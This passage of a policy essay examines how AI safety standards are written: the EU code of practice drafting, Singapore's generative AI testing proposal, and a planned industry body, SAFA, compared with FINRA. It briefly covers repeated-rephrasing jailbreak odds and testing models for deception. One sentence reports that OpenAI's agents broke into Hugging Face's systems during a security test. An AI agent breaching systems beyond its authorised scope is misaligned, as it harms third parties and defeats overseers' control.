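Only parts of the plan have happened. The institutes formed an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and they have run joint testing exercises. NIST has begun to write "zero drafts", early texts that it develops with a wide range of people and then offers to standards bodies. But Roberts and Ziosi judged the ties between formal bodies and the safety institutes weak. No safety institute is on ISO's list of SC 42's liaison organisations, though institutes can still send experts through their national bodies.

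Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became a centre whose goals include American dominance of AI standards. A government institute is independent of AI companies only if its government wants it to be. If its task is to help national companies succeed abroad, it would have much the same reason as those companies to prefer a test that suits them.

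### Singapore's proposed test for generative AI

The closest match to Fort's proposal came from Singapore's government agencies for digital media and enterprise, not from its safety institute. On 20 April 2026 the agencies proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind. Ler's *Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing* (2026) reports that SC 42 was to discuss it that week at a meeting in Singapore with more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts.

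The proposal covers benchmarking, in which testers give every system the same tasks, and red teaming, in which they try to make a system misbehave. It is meant to make results reproducible and comparable. At present, two developers can both report that their model is "95% safe" after running different tests.

As with cigarettes, the test conditions will matter enormously. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests when the tester asks once. If a persistent user can rephrase a request ten times, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the user gets an answer in

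1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

of cases. A standard that allows one attempt would make the model look much safer than a standard that allows ten. Developers will have a commercial interest in that choice, and they will also know more than anyone else about how real users behave.

The title in Digital Policy Alert's *International standard on quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems* (2026) suggests a narrower scope than "generative AI" does. Text-to-text systems answer written prompts in writing, so a test for them would not obviously cover an AI agent that operates a computer for hours. Much of the danger from such an agent lies in the actions it takes while it works.

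Digital Policy Alert listed the proposal as under deliberation in April, and there is no public record of a finished standard by early December 2026. Under ISO and IEC's current rules, a project that began in April 2026 could take until 2029 to reach the approval stage.

Work on formal standards for general-purpose models is under way, but work on standards for the dangers of frontier AI has barely begun. SC 42's business plan lists new projects on risks in generative AI, the resilience of AI systems and the reporting of AI incidents. None of the listed titles mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, though the project on risks may cover them. One working group's plans for five or more years ahead include a "potential AGI related topic" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks).

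### How the EU drafted its code

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, when no harmonised standard existed to explain them. The Act therefore provided for a code of practice, and the Commission's AI Office organised the drafting.

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Ziosi, who co-wrote the Oxford study. Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risk, technical measures against it, and governance. Systemic risk here means large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

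Almost 1,000 people and organisations joined the opening session on 30 September 2024. The chairs then worked in rounds, publishing a draft, collecting written comments, discussing the draft in working groups and writing the next version. Drafts appeared on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

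The short comment rounds favoured organisations with policy staff to spare. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the deadline for the second fell in mid-January, after the Christmas holidays.

Unlike the standards committees described so far, this process gave participants no vote, and the chairs did not need their consensus. By Raymond and DeNardis's definition, this makes it an open consultation rather than a multi-stakeholder body. A company could not gain influence by bringing in extra voters, but a consumer group could not block a bad clause either, so everyone had to persuade the same 13 people.

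### Separate sessions for model providers

Access to those 13 people therefore mattered a great deal, and model developers had more of it. The chairs held separate workshops for the developers in addition to the general meetings.

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl criticized this arrangement in an April 2025 report, *Coded for privileged access*. The report contrasted the providers' workshops, where providers could explain their objections at length and answer follow-up questions, with the large online meetings open to everyone else. Participants in those meetings had little chance to speak. They could mostly just submit questions through a polling tool and vote for other people's with emojis, so critics depended on a chair to choose their questions.

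Before the drafting began, the Commission justified the workshops by describing the providers as the main addressees of the code and promising to share minutes of their sessions with the other participants. The first point is reasonable, since the chairs needed to know whether a developer could carry out a proposed test. But it is a better reason to ask providers technical questions than to give them a separate chance to argue about which risks to cover. The code also affects people whom a model might harm, even though it does not address them. Critics can learn from the minutes what a company said, but usually too late to respond during the session.

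Unequal access is well documented, then, partly because the Commission announced it. Whether it changed the code is a separate matter.

### The risks that became optional

The dispute over the text centred on which systemic risks a provider had to assess. The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination in the main list. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks that providers could consider, and kept four in the main list:

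- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of human control

Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. They could point to the Act's preamble, which mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks such models can pose.

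A reasonable counterargument is that discrimination may fall outside the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A simple program can discriminate, whereas only a very capable model could give much help with a biological weapon. The Act also deals with biased recruitment software through its rules on high-risk systems. Critics can reply that an advanced model spreads the same bias through thousands of products at once, which a simple program cannot do.

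The final code took a middle position. It kept the same four risks as compulsory subjects but also required providers to look systematically for others, including risks to fundamental rights and to society. A provider that finds a serious risk of discrimination must treat it as a systemic risk, but does not have to assume from the start that one exists.

By Carpenter and Moss's test, this evidence of influence is suggestive but incomplete. Large companies objected to the drafts and had privileged access to the chairs, and a duty became lighter. But the published drafts do not show who asked for the change, and the chairs could have made it based on the Act's definition alone. The providers' written comments and the full minutes of their workshops would help settle the question. Outsiders could at least see how this clause changed between drafts, which they usually cannot do in JTC 21.

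The code goes further than ISO/IEC 42001 on dangerous capabilities. It names four dangers, requires providers to evaluate their models for them, and requires providers to send their safety frameworks to the AI Office. It also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed such an assessment or the provider cannot find anyone suitable. But providers still define their own levels of acceptable risk. The two developers with limits of 10 and 40 successful volunteers could both submit frameworks, but under the code the AI Office would see both limits and could challenge the limit of 40.

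### Who signed

The Commission's first list, in August 2025, had more than two dozen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

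Meta's refusal shows that the providers' workshops did not give every large company what it wanted. It is weaker evidence that the code is strict, because a company may reject even a mild obligation if it sees no benefit. The signatures are equally ambiguous, since companies may have signed because the chairs had weakened the text, or because the companies already did most of what it required and wanted an easier relationship with the regulator.

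### Committee and code compared

| | SC 42 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the text | Experts draft it, the chair judges consensus and national bodies vote | 13 chairs and vice-chairs appointed by the AI Office |
| Who has access | Experts sent by national bodies, and liaison organisations | Anyone the AI Office admitted could comment, and model providers also had separate workshops |
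| Time taken | 38 months for ISO/IEC 42001, from approved plan to publication | Just over nine months, from opening session to final text |
| What the public can read | Usually a late draft, through a national body, and then a standard for sale | Three drafts and the final code, all free |
| Legal effect in the EU | None by itself, and the Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 | Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, but it gives no presumption of conformity |

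The code was developed four times as fast as ISO/IEC 42001 and was much easier for outsiders to follow. This was possible because the process left out protections that slow a committee down, such as the duty to resolve sustained opposition and a national body's right to appeal. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on who is in charge. Thirteen independent academics and policy experts may resist a company better than a committee full of its engineers, but a future Commission could appoint different people.

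The code's legal position is also temporary. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the member states' AI Board accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance, and companies that do not sign must prove compliance another way. But under the Act, providers may rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is published. That standard would carry the full presumption of conformity.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems, and by early December 2026 the Official Journal had cited no standard for general-purpose models. If the Commission requests one, the drafting will move from the chairs it appointed for the code to a committee in which company employees can edit drafts and lead national delegations. Developers that disliked part of the code would then have a second chance to change it.

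## Standards bodies founded by frontier AI developers

AI companies could comment on the EU code, but the AI Office chose the people who wrote it. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began planning their own standards body. As founders, they would be able to choose its first leaders and decide who else could join.

### From a public watchdog to a private plan

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test frontier models before release. He wanted it to open within months, ideally before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* describes how it would work:

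1. The body sets benchmarks, and any model that reaches them counts as "frontier-class", whatever country it comes from.
2. Developers voluntarily share these models with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. At first it updates the tests every quarter.
4. Once the tests prove reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.

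Models below the benchmarks would be exempt. Industry would pay most of the cost, because the body would need a great deal of computing power and would have to compete with AI companies for staff. According to Fortune (2026), Hassabis wanted the board to include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Fortune also cites a Bloomberg report that the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would oversee the body.

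The fourth step depends on government support, because a private association cannot keep an uncooperative rival's model off the market. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order to provide it failed to win enough backing inside the Trump administration. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised the president against the idea.

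Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing an AI standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September and traced the idea to Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

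Most of what is known about SAFA's design comes from unnamed people whom The Information interviewed. The fullest summary of their account is in Chinese, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It lists four planned tasks:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made
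- certifying independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself, the main purpose of Hassabis's proposal. It was considering well-known people for the top posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the government's AI testing centre. His two posts suggest that experts with no ties to the companies may be hard to find. SAFA's organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list.

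There is no public record of a launch by early December 2026. The companies have meanwhile made other promises that overlap with SAFA's planned work, and each company can keep them without a joint standards body. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists audits and third-party evaluations among the accord's commitments. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the six would hire external auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a Russian state agency's report, quotes the statement.

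OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Paris call, a declaration that commits them, eight other AI companies and six governments to common technical standards. Google had not signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce it.

### What FINRA has that SAFA lacks

Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, through which an industry sets and enforces rules for its own members. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes rules for American securities brokers, monitors trading for manipulation, licenses staff and resolves disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees.

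FINRA's power over those members comes from federal law. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires most firms that trade securities for the public to register with the SEC and join a self-regulatory association, and FINRA is the only one for such firms. A broker expelled by FINRA therefore generally has to stop dealing with the public. A voluntary SAFA would not have this power, because a developer could leave and still release new models.

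The same law limits FINRA, which must submit proposed rule changes to the SEC. The SEC usually invites public comments and approves a change only if it fits the Act. Some changes, such as new fees, can take effect immediately, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself. A member that FINRA punishes can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2024, in a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm under its fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution restricts the power a private body may exercise without government supervision.

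| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal (July 2026) | SAFA (known by early December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | SEC | A federal body, reportedly the SEC | None planned |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers that serve the public | Voluntary at first, with a later duty to pass its tests | Undecided |
| Approval of rules | SEC, usually after public comment | Not specified | None announced |
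| Board | More public members than industry members, with industry seats reserved for small firms | Independent experts, open-source representatives and probably companies, in unspecified proportions | Unknown |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry | Unknown |
| Checks | Examines firms and monitors trading | Tests models before release | May or may not test models |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion and bans on individuals | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Unknown |
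| Appeals | FINRA, then the SEC, then the courts | Not specified | Unknown |

So far SAFA resembles FINRA mainly in that an industry would organise its own supervision. SAFA's founders could copy some other features by themselves, such as a board with a majority of outsiders. They could also sign contracts to pay a penalty for releasing a model early. But they could not force Meta or a Chinese developer to join.

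Even without a law, purchasing contracts and liability cases might give SAFA's standards some force. Companies with no say in SAFA would then have a strong reason to follow its rules.

FINRA's record also shows the risk of a narrow scope. Its examiners visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage, but he ran his investment fraud through an advisory business that FINRA had no authority to inspect. A body that checks AI models only shortly before release would have a similar gap in its oversight. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A standard that applied only to products being prepared for release to customers would not have prevented this.

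### Two kinds of industry body

SAFA's three founders already belong to another industry organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. They set it up with Microsoft in 2023 to promote safety research and standards, support independent evaluations and develop best practices, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes technical reports and briefs on topics such as safety frameworks and testing, which companies are not required to follow. Because its members are all companies, it is an industry consortium in Raymond and DeNardis's terms rather than a multi-stakeholder body.

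SAFA would add little to the Forum if it only published advice. One person who had taken part in the Forum's work similarly told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating another organisation.

Certifying auditors would be a more important change, because a certificate affects someone outside SAFA's membership. Suppose only six companies buy audits of frontier models and each pays an auditor $5 million a year. An auditor that works for all six loses a sixth of its income if one client leaves, and all of it if SAFA withdraws its certificate. If developers control SAFA, an auditor that fails a founder's model risks losing both the client and the certificate.

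### Private regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed another way to use private expertise. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they describe a system in which the government keeps control of the goals:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve it.
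3. Companies must buy supervision from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the results and can withdraw a regulator's licence.

Competition among regulators is meant to produce better methods. A regulator that finds a cheaper way to detect a dangerous model can win customers without lowering its safety standard. SAFA would have no competitors, at least at first, and no public authority would set its goals.

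Competition between regulators could also push standards down, because the regulated companies are the customers. A developer choosing between a strict regulator and a relaxed one may well prefer the relaxed one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring results, which is feasible for common accidents, such as collisions between self-driving cars, but much harder for rare disasters.

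For example, a careful regulator might reduce the chance of a disaster among its clients to 0.01% a year, while a careless one leaves it at 1%. The careless regulator still has a 95% chance of going five years without a disaster (0.99⁵) and an 82% chance of going 20. The two would have identical records for most of that time, so the government would have to judge the regulators' tests and reasoning as well as their results. That would require much of the technical staff that the system was supposed to make unnecessary.

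Two Californian bills applied parts of this idea. Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models as safe, and withdraw the designation if, for instance, an organisation lost its independence from the industry. A certificate would have put a developer in a stronger position if somebody sued over an injury its model had caused. The bill encouraged developers to seek supervision, whereas Hadfield and Clark's system would force them to buy it. The legal advantage also made lenient certification a more serious problem, because an injured person might find it harder to win compensation.

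Assembly Bill 1405, from the same year, dealt only with auditors. In its 2025 form it required them to enrol with a state agency, gave the public a way to report their misconduct and restricted conflicts of interest. It did not let auditors decide what counted as safe. SAFA would also keep a register of approved auditors, but unlike the state agency, it would answer to the companies that founded it.

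### Why developers might write good standards

Frontier developers know things that nobody else knows, because they see their models months before the public does and have records of failures that never caused visible harm. The field also changes quickly. SC 42 took 38 months to write ISO/IEC 42001, while Hassabis wanted new tests every quarter.

Common rules could also improve on what the companies do separately. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. If SAFA set one threshold for all its members, a developer could no longer use its own framework to obscure a laxer one.

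The government is also currently poorly equipped to do the job. Its testing centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Developers could easily fund a larger centre. The government's centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials said the centre had also been asked to report informally to the White House, which raises doubts about its independence.

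These reasons justify involving developers but give less support for putting them in charge. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access to the company resembles an employee's. If outsiders can see unreleased models, developers need not write the rules merely because they have the information. Congress could also collect the same money through a compulsory levy and give it to a public or independent tester.

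Technical knowledge also does not settle how much risk the public should accept. Hassabis himself said in December that AI raises deep questions that "cannot be left to technologists alone" (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026).

### Two opposite accusations

Critics accuse the developers of wanting rules that are either too weak or too strict. Both accusations concern capture, but the expected standards depend on which is correct.

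Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the first complaint, arguing that Amodei's moral concerns and commercial interests cannot be aligned. He points out that Amodei was worried about AI, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. He also objects to comparing outside monitors with bank regulators, because banks take their regulators seriously only when the government can impose serious penalties. This objection is especially strong for SAFA, whose sanctions are unknown.

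Amodei has since accepted part of this criticism. In November he called for legislation on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and the pace of development. He wrote that only a legal requirement could make every company comply, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. A company that wanted only to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for a law that could block its own models. But asking for a law carries little risk while Congress is passing none, and a company that supports regulation in general may resist a particular clause.

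David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large laboratories could absorb its fixed costs but makers of small custom models could not. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small developers. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $40 billion would spend 0.05% of it on them, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%.

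Hassabis proposed exempting models below the frontier benchmarks, which could remove most of that burden. A company that adapts a small model for hospitals, for example, would pay nothing. But much would depend on who sets the benchmarks. Founders could set them low enough to impose costs on companies that are catching up, or high enough to exempt a dangerous model because it performs poorly on the chosen tests.

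Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel". He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to face SAFA's first assessments, but its standards could apply to them later. They would save money at first, but might have no say in a test they later have to pass. FINRA handles this better by reserving some board seats for small firms.

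The opponents have commercial interests too. Cohere competes with the founders. Nvidia sells chips to companies that want to build models quickly, and The Information's sources say its chief executive also opposed new oversight. Their opposition is not good evidence that SAFA would be strict or unfair.

Evidence about the finished standard could help distinguish the charge that it is too weak from the charge that it excludes newcomers. If SAFA's rules often force the founders to delay or change their own models, the first charge becomes less plausible. If the founders pass easily while newcomers with equally safe models drop out because of the cost, the second becomes stronger. The charges could both be true, for example if SAFA required expensive paperwork but allowed a high level of risk.

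Competition law complicates the most ambitious version of the plan, Hassabis's suggestion that SAFA might eventually coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers. Rivals that agree to delay their products may reduce a danger, but they also limit what customers can buy, and *Allied Tube* showed that an association's private rules do not protect its members from an antitrust suit. A statute could permit such an agreement and put an agency in charge of it. Without such a statute, SAFA might avoid the decisions that would cost its members the most.

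### Could SAFA replace laws?

The existence of a private standards body can give legislators a reason not to pass a law. They may wait to see whether the body works, or adopt its standards because they have nothing else ready.

Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, could make that choice harder to reverse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a regulatory framework that OpenAI published before the plans for SAFA became public. It found that OpenAI had specified pre-emption in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. If Congress enacted pre-emption first, schemes like California's could disappear before anyone had built a replacement.

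Supporters of pre-emption can reply that 50 different state rules would be expensive to follow, especially for a small developer. That is a reasonable argument for a single national rule only if such a rule exists. Congress could delay pre-emption until an independent body has published its thresholds, tested several models and shown that it can enforce its decisions.

SAFA might also struggle to become the basis for international rules, which was Hassabis's hope for his proposed body. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why foreign developers would submit to an American body, and reports that China wants a global organisation open to all countries. If companies could join SAFA only by invitation, other governments could also cite the WTO's principles to argue that its documents were not international standards, as the Appellate Body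 decided about the organisation in the tuna dispute.

### Applying the four premises

SAFA has published no standard, so it is too early to say that the industry has captured it. The argument's first premise, that affected companies hold most of the seats, is true of the founding group but may not be true of the eventual board. If outsiders held most of the board's votes, the premise would no longer be true of the board, though developers could still fill the technical committees.

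Whoever sits on the board, the founders are likely to have great influence over the text. They started the project, are choosing its leaders and know the most about the models. If they also write the tests, they could have the same advantage as CORESTA, which supplied the cigarette committee with its methods and its research.

The founders' interests also differ from the public's on some clauses. For example, a test might delay a model by four weeks and cost its developer $200 million in sales, but reduce the expected damage from misuse by $1 billion. If the developer would have paid for only $100 million of that damage, it would lose $100 million by accepting the test, even though the benefit to society would be five times the cost. All three founders could face similar figures, so rivalry between them would not necessarily produce a stricter test.

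To test the last premise, that the standard falls short of what the public interest required, critics need a finished text and a benchmark chosen beforehand. SAFA could provide that benchmark by stating in its founding documents which harms it intends to prevent and how it will measure success. If SAFA presents itself as protecting public safety, critics can reasonably hold it to that aim.

### Designing against capture

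SAFA's founders could make several choices now, before any particular model depends on the result, most obviously about who sits on the board. A majority of public members, as at FINRA, is a sensible minimum, but much depends on who decides which members count as independent, as it does at ANSI and FSC. Outside organisations should therefore nominate the public members, and all members should disclose their investments, research grants and consulting clients.

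Reliance on founders' money can undermine a balanced board. If three founders each provide $90 million of a $300 million budget, any one of them could cut the budget by 30% by leaving after an unwelcome decision. Payments fixed for five years would weaken that threat, and a levy required by law would remove it almost entirely. SAFA could also collect audit fees centrally and assign the auditors itself, so a developer could not replace an auditor who asked difficult questions.

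Different people should write the rules, run the tests and decide whether a model passes. Developers could suggest tests and point out errors, and an independent laboratory could keep some questions secret so that nobody could train a model to answer them. Hassabis's proposal already included such secret tests. SAFA would also need authority over models in training and internal use, since a dangerous agent can cause harm before customers receive it.

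Outsiders can judge SAFA's work only if SAFA publishes its drafts, the comments on them and its reasons for accepting or rejecting each comment, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The record should name whoever proposed each clause. Smaller developers and groups that speak for the public should be able to appeal, because if only members could, most appeals would be against rules that members considered too strict.

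None of these measures would bind a developer that refused to join. To bind one, the government would have to require compliance, approve SAFA's rules and be able to replace them, as the SEC can with FINRA's. It would also need enough experts of its own to recognise a weak test, and the American testing centre could hardly provide them on $10 million a year.
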